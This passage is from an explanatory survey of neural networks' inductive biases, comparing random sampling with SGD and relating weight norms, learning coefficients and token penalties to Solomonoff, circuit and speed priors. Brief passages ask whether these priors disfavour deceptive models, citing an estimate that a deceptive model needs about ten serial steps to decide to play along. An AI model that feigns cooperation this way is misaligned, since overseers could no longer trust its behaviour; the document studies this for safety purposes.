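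Average test accuracy doesn't require choosing a scale. Widening the networks improved accuracy with SGD but mostly left it unchanged with Guess and Check, and the probability that a random network fits the training set also stayed about the same. Adding layers lowered accuracy with Guess and Check, and either lowered it with SGD or made no difference. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful. Most of their training sets had 32 images or fewer, but a check with 128 images of zeros and sevens gave the same pattern.

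### Estimating volumes without waiting for a fit

With larger training sets, the volumes of weight space to be compared are far too small to hit by random sampling. Statistical physicists have the same problem when they count the arrangements of a material's atoms that have a given energy, because those arrangements can be extremely rare. They call the logarithm of such a count or volume *entropy*. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of their methods to a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Among the weights that fit the training points, networks with very high test accuracy occupied the largest volume.

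Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to four tasks. At low training loss, the test performance that occupied the most volume in weight space was generally as good as or better than SGD's. This supports the volume hypothesis and conflicts with Peleg and Hein's result. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, which the peer-reviewed 2026 version also reports, and in one example it faded once the network was 1,000 units wide. Yang and colleagues had to limit the weights to a fixed range because an unlimited space has infinite volume. Their comparison therefore uses a uniform prior over that range, which may not match the distribution of SGD's initial weights.

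*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) studies *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. It finds that gradient-based training can get trapped in solutions that generalise poorly, even though solutions that generalise well fill more of the parameter space. In that case, choosing solutions more nearly in proportion to their volume would have led to better generalisation.

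### Wang–Landau sampling

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, and tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Their networks sorted handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes. Each weight could only be +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of networks is the number of networks in it. The smallest architecture had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

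Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that correctly classify A training images and Q test images. The aim is to find the Q that maximizes g for networks with no training errors. g falls so quickly on either side of this value that Guess and Check would almost always end near it.

An ordinary random walk through the settings would hardly ever reach a network without training errors. The *Wang–Landau algorithm*, which physicists introduced in 2001, corrects for this by making the walk avoid results that it has already seen often:

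1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates.
4. Multiply the estimate for the network's current pair by f, and record the visit.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, clear the record of visits, replace f by its square root, and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

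Suppose that, among networks that fit the training set, 60% test accuracy is a thousand times as common as 70%. A walk that accepted every change would visit 60% a thousand times as often as 70%. Once the estimates reflect this ratio, the walk accepts only one in a thousand of the proposed changes from 70% to 60%, and the visits even out. If the estimate for 60% is too low, the walk goes there too often, and each visit raises the estimate. Each reduction in f makes these corrections smaller.

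Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel, each restricted to part of the range of test accuracies, and swapped networks between walks whose ranges overlapped. The walks covered only networks with at most five training errors, and only a ten-percentage-point range of test accuracy. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk.

### Results for 30, 300 and 600 images

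For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks with SGD and with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from the whole training set. Each weight must be −1 or +1, so gradients can't change it gradually. The training method therefore stores a real number for each weight and uses only its sign in the network. The test accuracies for the smallest architecture on MNIST were:

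| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead over random sampling shrinks from 27.4 percentage points to 11.7 and then to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate.

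The trend is less regular across all six combinations of architecture and data set. SGD's lead fell in every case between 30 and 300 images, but it rose in three of the six between 300 and 600. These increases were about one point or less and may be noise, since SGD's results typically varied by several points between runs. At 600 images SGD was still ahead in every case, by 6.7 to 11.7 points.

Some shrinking of the lead in percentage points is also expected as all the accuracies rise, because fewer errors remain. But in the table, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. In this experiment, random sampling therefore improves greatly with more data, but whether it is catching up depends on the measure and the optimiser.

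The amount of data alone also seems unlikely to explain why the earlier studies disagree. Pakman and colleagues say Yang and colleagues used large training sets, but the 2025 preprint used only 250 images for its MNIST task. With 300 images, Pakman and colleagues still found SGD ahead by 6.5 to 14.9 points. The studies also differ in their networks, in whether weights are continuous or binary, and in how researchers trained the comparison networks, any of which might account for part of the disagreement.

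### Why width and depth matter

The experiments also disagree about width. In the binary networks, a wider layer improved random sampling in five of six cases, whereas Peleg and Hein saw almost no effect. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a model simple enough for proofs. The learner has to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of its entries. It represents the matrix as a product of d weight matrices,

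W = W_d · … · W₂ · W₁,

where d is the depth and the size k of the inner matrices is the width. Some versions also apply a nonlinear function between the factors.

Suppose a two-by-two matrix has 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 below the 1, and we don't know the fourth entry. If the matrix has *rank one*, meaning that its rows are multiples of one another, the fourth entry must be 6. Without that assumption, it could be any number.

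Alexander and colleagues prove that as the width grows at a fixed depth, the entries of a randomly drawn W become independent draws from a normal distribution, so the three known entries give no information about the fourth. Guess and Check still finds matrices that match the measurements, but its chance of getting the rest right approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the data. With normally distributed weights, this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The theorem covers linear networks and those with antisymmetric activation functions such as tanh. For linear networks of depth two, earlier work had proved that gradient descent from very small starting weights recovers a low-rank matrix from suitable measurements, with probability approaching 1 as the width grows. According to Alexander and colleagues, this is the first proven case in which Guess and Check generalises worse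 than gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect in this model. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so nearly all draws that match the three known entries also have a fourth entry close to 6. If the true matrix has rank one and the learner rescales the weights to keep the product at a fixed size, the probability that Guess and Check fails shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Depth helps here because it makes the prior favour matrices close to rank one, like the true matrix, so the theorem is no reason to expect the same benefit for a matrix of high rank.

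The result on width is compatible with the Gaussian-process experiments, in which infinitely wide networks generalised well, because the inputs differ. In the theorem, each column of W is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and no two of these inputs have their 1 in the same place. In the experiments, similar images get correlated outputs even from an infinitely wide random network, so one image's label gives information about another's. The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold for the training loss. Without stronger assumptions, Alexander and colleagues leave open whether a stricter threshold at each width would let Guess and Check generalise.

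### The volume around one trained network

None of these methods can handle a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, therefore measure something smaller, the *local volume* around a single trained network. Starting from its weights, they move in a random direction until the network's outputs differ from the original by more than a set amount, and record the distance. They repeat this in many directions. If r(u) is the distance in direction u and n is the number of weights, the volume of the region is

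V = c_n · E[r(u)^n],

where c_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and E is the average over all directions. In practice, they weight the volume by the probability distribution of the starting weights, so the result is the probability that a random draw lands in the region.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate this probability at 1 in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. The region contains networks whose predictions differ from Pythia's by less than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) of Kullback–Leibler divergence on average. The estimate is probably too low. Because the distance is raised to the power of n, here about 31 million, a direction in which the region extends twice as far counts 2^31,000,000 times as much, and a random sample will almost certainly miss the directions in which it extends farthest. They reduce this problem by sampling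 more often in directions where the outputs change slowly, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volume.

Guess and Check and Wang–Landau sampling estimate the typical test accuracy among all weights that fit the training set. A local volume covers only the weights that one can reach in a straight line from a particular network without changing its behaviour much. It leaves out distant weights that compute the same function, such as those produced by swapping units within a layer. It is therefore closer to a lower bound on the network prior of one function than to a test of which functions dominate.

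The method can still compare networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an extra loss term that rewarded errors on a separate set of images. Both fit the ordinary training data, but the second generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. This agrees with the volume hypothesis's claim that solutions that generalise better occupy more volume. It doesn't show that volume determines which solutions SGD finds. Testing that would require measuring how many starting weights lead to each behaviour, which Scherlis and Belrose leave to future work. They think real training probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. They find it more plausible that SGD reaches different low-loss regions in proportion to their prior probability, even if it distributes the weights within each region differently.

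### Equal accuracy and equal distributions

If random sampling and SGD reached the same accuracy, the optimiser's bias would not be needed to explain how well networks generalise. But the two methods could still differ in how often they find each function. The test set of zeros and sevens contains 2,008 images, and there are about 10¹⁷¹ ways to get exactly 100 of them wrong, so both methods could have an error rate of 5% without ever producing the same labelling.

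SGD and sampling without gradients can both reach perfect test accuracy and still favour different functions. Take again the classifier that can sort by colour or by shape. Suppose each rule takes up half of the parameter volume that fits the training data, but every SGD run learns to sort by colour. If colour and shape also go together in the test set, both methods score 100%, but they will disagree on half of the runs once the colours are swapped. Detecting this difference requires comparing how often each method finds each function, as Mingard and colleagues did, and testing on inputs where the functions differ.

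A reliable difference in accuracy is more informative, because two identical distributions must have the same average accuracy. The results of Peleg and Hein and of Pakman and colleagues therefore rule out exact sampling from the posterior in the networks they tested. But the departure from the posterior need not be large on a logarithmic scale. If two functions again have posterior probabilities of 90% and 10%, and their test accuracies are 80% and 98%, random sampling averages 81.8%. If SGD reverses the two probabilities, it averages 96.2%. The difference of 14.4 percentage points is about what Peleg and Hein found, yet the reversal changes the odds between the functions by a factor of only 81, less than two orders of magnitude.

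## When training could approximate a chosen prior

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the Solomonoff, speed and circuit priors have no bearing on neural networks. They argued that deep learning adjusts the weights of one arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time never change, rather than searching over Turing machines or circuits of different sizes. Hubinger replied that the formalism could easily be restricted to algorithms of a fixed size. He was then challenged to show a Solomonoff prior in which every program has the same length.

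The coin-flip definition of the Solomonoff prior shows how a uniform distribution over tapes of equal length can favor short programs. Suppose all 1,000-bit tapes are equally probable and each is run on the universal machine. A self-delimiting program of 100 bits never reads the other 900, so 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tapes begin with it, a share of 2^(−100). A program of 120 bits gets a share of 2^(−120). Short programs get more weight because they leave more of the tape unused. The fixed tape length excludes only programs longer than 1,000 bits.

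Unused weights can have the same effect in a network. A weight of zero removes a connection, and a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero has no influence on the output, whatever its incoming weights are. A network of fixed size can therefore implement computations of different effective sizes, and the smaller ones leave more weights free. The objection still applies to running time, because an ordinary network takes the same time to run whatever its weights are. A preference for small computations also need not match any of the three priors.

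### Three conditions

Suppose a developer wants SGD to behave like a sample from the Solomonoff posterior. If f and g both fit the training set S, then f should be 2^(K(g) − K(f)) times as likely as g. Two discrepancies can distort these odds. Let a(f) be the number of bits by which −log₂ P(f) exceeds K(f), where P(f) is the network prior. Let b(f) be the base-2 logarithm of the SGD probability of f divided by its Bayesian posterior. Then

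log₂ [P_SGD(f|S) / P_SGD(g|S)] = K(g) − K(f) + a(g) − a(f) + b(f) − b(g).

The odds are right if the terms in a and b nearly cancel. In general, this takes three conditions:

1. *Expressibility:* the network can compute the functions in question. If it can't compute f, then P(f) is zero and a(f) is infinite.
2. *Translation:* the preference over weights becomes the intended preference over functions, so that a is about the same for all functions that fit.
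3. *Optimisation:* the optimiser respects that preference, so that b is about the same for all functions that fit.

A circuit prior replaces K with the description length of the smallest circuit, and a speed prior replaces it with a complexity measure that includes running time.

The acceptable variation in a and b depends on the difference in complexity that matters to the developer. If an honest model needs a 50-bit pointer that a deceptive model doesn't, a variation of more than 50 bits can hide or reverse the difference in their prior probabilities. In the digit experiments of Mingard and colleagues, the probabilities of common functions under SGD and under the posterior typically differed by less than a factor of ten, so b was within about three bits of zero. For the parity of 20 bits in their discrete network of ANDs and ORs, a is on the order of ten million bits. Translation can therefore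 fail much more badly than optimisation, at least for functions that SGD finds often enough to be counted.

Training can also approximate a prior by minimising a penalty R(θ) added to the loss. A function's penalty is the lowest R(θ) of any weights θ that compute it. This penalty must rank functions as the intended prior does (translation), and training must get close to the minimum of the combined objective (optimisation). Training would then produce the most probable function rather than a random draw from the posterior.

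### Wide networks and narrow targets

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, worked out how unused weights affect the network prior. They assume that a narrow network, the *teacher*, generated the labels. A wider network of the same depth, the *student*, has to learn them. Each of the student's weights takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

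Take a network with d₀ inputs, one hidden layer and no biases, and let the teacher have d* hidden units and the student d. The student computes the teacher's function if d* of its units copy the teacher's and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. This fixes d₀d* + d weights. The incoming weights of the unused units can have any value, so

P(f) ≥ Q^(−(d₀d* + d)).

With 100 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and Q = 16, the student has 101,000 weights, which take 404,000 bits to write down. Only 1,500 of them have to take particular values, so −log₂ P(f) is at most 6,000.

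The number of examples that Guess and Check needs depends on this smaller figure. It takes about 1/P(f) draws to hit on the teacher's function, so the method in effect chooses from a list of that many candidates, drawn up before it sees the data. An inaccurate candidate is unlikely to fit many examples by accident. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

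[−ln P(f) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

In the example, about 83,500 training examples guarantee an error below 5% with 99% probability. A bound that counts every possible setting of the student's weights would require 5.6 million. With 200,000 examples, inaccurate networks almost certainly make up less than one part in 10⁴⁰⁰ of the volume of weight settings that fit the training data.

In deeper networks, each copied unit must also be unaffected by the unused units in the layer below. If the teacher has 50 units in each of two neighbouring layers and the student has 1,000, copying the teacher fixes about 50,000 weights between those layers. Many architectures give each unit an adjustable scale factor, and setting it to zero switches the unit off. This reduces the number of fixed weights and scale factors to about 4,500. A seemingly minor choice of architecture can therefore change the prior considerably.

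This result limits P(f) from below, whereas the simplicity-bias bound limits it only from above. For example, a ReLU network can compute the parity of 20 bits with 20 hidden units, each of which receives the number of ones in the input minus a different threshold. If the student has 1,000 hidden units and its weights and biases are whole numbers from −32 to 31, setting 1,421 of them to particular values is enough to implement this solution. Each value takes six bits to specify, so −log₂ P(f) is at most 8,526, compared with about ten million for the discrete network. This is still far from Solomonoff's prior, because a program for the parity of 20 bits can be much shorter than 8,526 bits.

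The theorem substantially supports the idea that a fixed network can favour small computations, but the bias is towards narrow networks. A narrow network is closer to a small circuit than to a short program, because a network without loops has to unroll any loop in the program. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it remains open whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it implies for practical optimisers.

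### Weight decay and program length

*Weight decay* is a standard part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction after each step. With plain SGD, this is equivalent to penalizing the sum of the squared weights in the loss. Musat proves that, in one kind of network, the smallest possible sum is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity.

The network is a *looped transformer*. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes a sequence in blocks, and in each block every position can draw on information from the others. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of blocks with different weights. The looped version applies the same block repeatedly until the network signals that it has finished, and adds an empty position to the sequence at each step. These positions serve as memory, so the network can imitate any Turing machine, which satisfies expressibility.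 Each weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum. Let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network computes f. Then

N(f)/δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns the weights into a program for f. If k weights are non-zero, at most k units receive any input, and one can delete the rest. Recording each non-zero weight then takes about log₂ k bits for its position, plus a constant number of bits on average for everything else. These records and a fixed simulator together form a program for f, so K(f) is at most about k log₂ k, and k is therefore at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f). Each non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the sum of squares, which gives the lower limit on N(f).

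The other half turns a program into weights by storing its bits in the *positions* of the non-zero weights. Four non-zero entries can be arranged in an 8 × 8 grid in 635,376 ways, enough to store 19 bits, or almost five per non-zero weight. As the program grows, the number of bits each non-zero weight can store approaches the logarithm of the program's length. A relatively small number of additional weights read the grid entry by entry and copy the program into memory. A fixed set of weights, the same for every program, then simulates a universal machine running the program.

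The formula and the recipe in the proof converge slowly as programs get longer. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the recipe uses about 375,000 for the grid alone. At a trillion bits, the recipe still uses about twice as many as the formula gives.

Musat then considers a training objective that adds the data's log loss, in bits, to a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty has to be about log₂ K bits for each non-zero weight of size δ, where K is the length in bits of the best description of the data and model together. If K is a million, the penalty is about 20 bits per weight. K depends on the task, so a developer would need to know roughly how complex the task is before training. With the right penalty, the function that minimizes this objective compresses the data almost as well as the best choice under Solomonoff's prior, in the sense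 that the ratio of their total description lengths approaches 1.

A ratio close to 1 is a much weaker guarantee than the additive constant in the invariance theorem. If the best total is a million bits, a solution that is 1% worse takes 10,000 more bits, and Solomonoff's prior would assign it a probability 2^10,000 times lower. The result explains why a low weight norm might go with good compression, but it can't be used to choose between two models that differ by a 50-bit pointer.

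The result also concerns only global minima. No training method can always find them, because that would amount to computing K, at least approximately. Musat's paper leaves open what weight norm real training reaches. Training for large models also usually applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, which is not equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss.

### Random weights in looped networks

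Musat proves a partly negative result about whether drawing small random weights can produce the Solomonoff prior directly. The result applies to looped transformers whose weights are independent draws from the same distribution. As the network grows, the expected number of non-zero weights either increases without limit or approaches a finite number. If it increases without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value falls to zero. If it stays finite, nearly all the networks never output anything, because a few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network almost never form a path to the output.

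A prior that lowers a function's probability by a fixed factor for each unit of N(f) doesn't work either. The number of functions that need k non-zero weights grows faster than exponentially with k, so the unnormalized probabilities sum to infinity, as they did for circuits with a fixed penalty per gate.

This does not contradict the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues. Nearly all the weights in their networks are non-zero, but most have no effect, which makes simple functions common. A network with a very large weight norm can therefore compute a simple function. Musat leaves open whether random looped networks with many non-zero weights also favour short programs. The link between weight norm and program length applies to minimising a penalty, and nobody has yet extended it to sampling from a posterior.

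### Weight size and circuit size

In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) proves a related theorem about circuits and *residual networks* (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. ResNets output real numbers, so he asks how many AND, OR and NOT gates a circuit needs to approximate a ResNet's function to within an error ε.

His measure of a network's complexity, R, is roughly the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly the output responds to it, though the theorem requires a more conservative version. A network with a low R is easy to prune. One can delete connections at random, strengthen the remaining ones to compensate, and keep the output within ε of the original with only about R²/ε² connections. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, however large the original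 network was. A circuit of roughly that size can then compute the pruned network.

Jacot also proves a result in the other direction, constructing a ResNet of limited complexity from a sequence of increasingly accurate circuits. But in the worst case, converting a circuit to a network and back squares the number of gates, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest circuit's size. In the puzzle example, the tailored algorithm needed about 10,000 gates and the lookup table about 20,000. Squaring 10,000 gives a limit of about 100 million gates, so the guarantee does not rule out the lookup table.

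R also penalises sharp changes in the output. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs few gates, but its value under the ResNet measure is infinite. Minimising R would therefore differ from following a circuit prior even if the squared gap disappeared.

The theorem appeals mainly because it may offer a way around the difficulty of finding small circuits. In many problems, halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Jacot calls this regime "Harder than Monte Carlo", because averaging random samples needs four times as many samples to halve the error. In this regime, the set of functions that circuits of limited size can approximate is nearly *convex*, which means that a blend of two such functions also needs only a fairly small circuit. Convex problems have no false minima to trap an optimiser. But SGD adjusts the network's weights, and the problem is not convex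 in the weights. Jacot has yet to prove that gradient descent reaches an approximate solution, and lists this as a goal for future work.

His R also differs from the weight decay penalty, which squares the weights and treats them all alike. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it is not yet clear whether practical optimisers minimise R. The result is therefore mostly about translation, and its guarantee is loose.

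### The learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, which rests on theorems by Sumio Watanabe, measures a solution's complexity by the volume of nearby weights with similar loss. The volume of weights whose excess loss is below ε scales as ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. Hennick and De Baerdemacker used a local version of this coefficient.

If the excess loss of a single weight w is w², the loss stays below ε for w between −√ε and √ε. The volume is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If d weights each add their own square to the excess loss, λ is d/2, so two such weights have a λ of 1. But if only the product of two weights affects the output, and the excess loss is (w₁w₂)², either weight can be large when the other is close to zero. The volume then shrinks like ε^(1/2) times a logarithm, so λ is 1/2 again. The learning coefficient can therefore be much lower than half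 the number of weights.

Let Z be the model's evidence for n independent examples. Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions,

−ln Z = nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

where L is the average log loss of the best weights on the data and m is a whole number that describes the shape of the region around them. In the example with the product, m is 2. With a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits to the description length of the data. Of two regions of weight space that fit equally well and have the same m, the one whose coefficient is lower by 1 has about a million times the posterior probability, apart from a factor that does not depend on n. The preference becomes stronger as data accumulate, because more data require more precise weights.

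Troiani and Murfet connect this formula to Solomonoff's prior. They had shown that M gives any data at least a constant fraction of the model's evidence. Watanabe's formula then gives

−ln M(data) ≤ nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The geometric measure of simplicity thus appears in a bound on the length of the best program description. The theorem requires, among other things, that the model's probabilities be computable and stay above some positive minimum.

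Dominance guarantees the inequality in only one direction, and the reverse can fail badly. A short program prints the binary digits of π, so M needs few bits to encode a million of them, while a model that treats the digits as independent coin flips needs about a million bits. So a low learning coefficient guarantees a short description relative to that model, but a short program may exist even when the coefficient is high. The theorem also doesn't establish where SGD ends up.

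### Training for a short description

One can also build the preference into the training objective. The *minimum description length* principle chooses the weights h that minimise the total number of bits needed to describe the weights and then the labels:

L(h) = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, h),

where α is a prior over weights. Ordinary training without weight decay keeps only the second term. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, asked which choices of α would make this minimum as good as one based on Kolmogorov complexity.

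They prove that such choices exist for transformers. They use a compiler that translates symbolic programs into transformer weights to build a network that simulates a universal machine. The network reads its program from a sequence of learned symbols placed before the input. The number of layers limits the running time, and the length of the sequence limits the program's length and memory. If α assigns probability 2^(−ℓ(z)) to the network for a program z, the minimum of L(h) is within a constant of the best total under the same time and memory limits. As these limits rise, this minimum approaches the best total for unrestricted programs, again up to a constant.

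That α gives zero probability to all other weights, so gradient descent could not use it. Shaw and colleagues constructed a smoother objective. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and groups of weights share a prior made of several bell curves. A group has a short description if its weights cluster around a few shared values. A weight that doesn't affect the output can keep its prior distribution and adds nothing to the description's length, like an unread bit on a program tape. All layers use the same weights, since otherwise the description would grow with the number of layers. Shaw and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for this objective.

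The researchers tested it on parity. The network learned from sequences of zeros and ones and then had to classify sequences unlike those in training, mainly longer ones. They also compiled a solution by hand to see how it would score on the objective.

| Starting weights | Objective | Description of the weights, in bits | Training accuracy | Accuracy beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
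| Random | Ordinary log loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The correct solution scored clearly better on the objective, and its weights needed about 3,000 times fewer bits. Training from random weights did not find it, or anything with a comparable description length. The known solution shows that the architecture could express the program and that the objective ranked it correctly, so the failure lies in the optimisation.

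To find the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy its input. Training failed to reach the hand-built solution there too. In that solution the shared prior had several narrow peaks, but during training it had collapsed into a single one, which makes precise weights expensive. They consider this a possible culprit and suggest either a different way to optimise the objective or a different objective. (Path dependence offers more general reasons why an optimiser may miss a solution that its objective favours.)

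### Training on the outputs of random programs

A developer can also put the prior into the training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on universal Turing machines and trained networks to predict the outputs symbol by symbol.

This might work because a predictor minimises its expected log loss by giving each possible next bit its true probability. Suppose that each program is a string of random coin flips, with a limit on its running time. Among the outputs that begin with a string x, the fraction that continue with a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where M is computed from programs within the time limit. A perfectly trained network would therefore make Solomonoff's predictions for time-limited programs without running any programs itself. In the earlier example with five programs, it would learn to give a ninth 1 a probability of about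 92.5%.

Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that such data can teach networks universal prediction strategies. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Cowsik and colleagues have since extended the approach by developing the generator of random programs alongside the network. The time limit excludes slow programs but does not penalise the others for their running time, so the target is neither the full Solomonoff prior nor a speed prior.

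This method produces a network whose predictions follow a chosen prior, but training need not select weights according to that prior. The network extrapolates from the beginning of a new sequence while its weights stay fixed. The weights it learned still depend on the network prior and on SGD. Ebtekar and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems. They argue that if the network predicts new sequences well, the training data cannot be the only reason.

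The same reasoning about log loss implies that an ordinary language model's ideal predictions follow the distribution of its training text. Some researchers have nevertheless claimed that this training approximates Solomonoff induction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the claim in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They note that a later version of one such argument explicitly assumes a prior already close to Solomonoff's. That version therefore assumes the translation condition above instead of proving it.

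They also tested how well 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predicted digit sequences from a set of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. By the usual bound, a Bayesian mixture that gives this code a prior weight of 10% has a total log loss at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits higher than the code's. After 24 digits, the best model's loss was 4.5 bits higher than the code's, the median model's 36.5 and the worst model's 128.

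Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the bound settled at 7 to 13 bits behind. A mixture that gave the simple code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192 would do the same. Those three models are therefore compatible with some mixture, though not one with a 10% weight, while others kept losing ground. The models also gave some probability to symbols that could never occur in the sequences, which accounts for part of the loss. The test counts against the claim that these models already predict like a Solomonoff mixture. It leaves open whether SGD favoured simple functions when it chose their weights. (The lead author has a company affiliation, and the paper argues for an alternative based on explicit programs.)

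### Serial steps and reasoning tokens

None of these methods penalises running time. In Musat's looped network, another pass through the same block adds nothing to the weight norm, just as another pass through a loop adds nothing to a program's length. By contrast, a network without loops cannot carry out a computation that needs more serial steps than its layers provide. For example, when squaring a number a million times modulo a large number with unknown factors, each squaring needs the previous result, and nobody knows a shortcut.

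Fixed depth is therefore a cut-off, not a speed prior. It gives zero probability to computations that need too many serial steps, but it doesn't favour a computation that needs five layers over one that needs fifty. In a residual network, an unused layer can pass its input on unchanged, so weight decay favours leaving layers unused. But weight decay penalises the size of the weights, and a looped network can take more steps without increasing that penalty by reusing the same weights.

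Language models can exceed the cap by writing out intermediate steps. A model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass through the network. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 reasoning tokens before its answer can perform up to a million layer computations in sequence. Musat cites proofs that transformers with such intermediate tokens can imitate any Turing machine, even with constant-precision weights. Shaw and colleagues suggest treating the number of generated tokens as the time limit, which would let running time grow without adding layers.

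The extra steps have a bottleneck, because a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only through the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each pass can send back at most 17 bits this way, although later passes can also use the intermediate results of earlier ones at the same depth. A serial computation with a large working memory may therefore need many tokens for each of its steps.

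Developers can limit or penalise these tokens in several ways, which correspond to different versions of a speed prior.

| Method | What it does to slow computations |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers and no reasoning tokens | Excludes those with too many serial steps and treats the rest alike |
| Maximum number of tokens | Limits the time on the slowest input |
| Fixed penalty per token, averaged over the training inputs | Penalises average running time, in whole passes through the network |
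| Penalty on the logarithm of the number of tokens | Charges the same amount for each doubling, as Levin's measure does |

All of the token-based methods count passes through the network and ignore the computation within each pass. Carlsmith estimates that a deceptive model needs at least ten serial steps to decide to play along. In a 100-layer network, those steps might fit into a single pass that the model needs for its task anyway, so the penalty would not count them. Deceptive reasoning would increase the penalty only if it made the model write more tokens, for instance because it was too long for one pass.

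A token penalty also favours any change that shortens the output, including storing answers in the weights. A penalty on serial running time can similarly favour a lookup table. Weight decay would discourage memorising many answers, so a developer might combine it with the token penalty. If Musat's theorem carries over to networks that reason in tokens, the global minimum of the combined penalty would roughly minimise program length plus running time. That sum resembles the measure KT, which tracks circuit size, so the two penalties together could in principle approximate a circuit prior. This would require the number of tokens to reflect most of the work and the optimiser to come close to the minimum, which it failed to do for parity.

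## Path dependence and the problem of reaching a solution

When Shaw and colleagues trained a network on parity, it failed to find a solution that scored far better on its objective than the one it reached. If SGD often misses solutions in this way, the solution it reaches depends on how training proceeds as well as on which solutions are simple or fill a large volume.

### What path dependence covers

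In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger treat path dependence, the sensitivity of the final model's behaviour to the details and order of training, as a cluster of properties that they suspect, without proof, go together. Four of these matter most for priors:

- *Variance across runs.* The same set-up with different random seeds produces models that behave differently or work differently inside.
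- *Sensitivity to the set-up.* Two laboratories use broadly the same architecture and method, but small differences in implementation lead to different models.
- *Stable clusters.* Models fall into a few distinct types. For example, some store the fact that apples are red in two units of one layer, and others store it in a different component. A small nudge to the weights fades during further training, while a large one moves the model to the other type for good.
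- *Survival of early circuits.* Learned circuits that form early still do the same job at the end of training.

These properties can occur separately. For example, a network might learn the same early circuits in every run and keep them all, so its early history would matter a great deal even though runs never differed. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether models that change little during training tend to differ more between runs.

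Sensitivity to deliberate intervention is different from sensitivity to the random start. Suppose that all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same solution. A brief early change, such as 100 steps with an extra penalty on the weights, might still send training to the rare solution, since this takes only about 50 bits of selection. Readers who discussed this case disagreed about whether to call it path dependence. This sensitivity matters to a developer who wants to steer training, but the claim that SGD samples from a posterior concerns only how often ordinary training reaches each solution.

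### Ranking finished solutions

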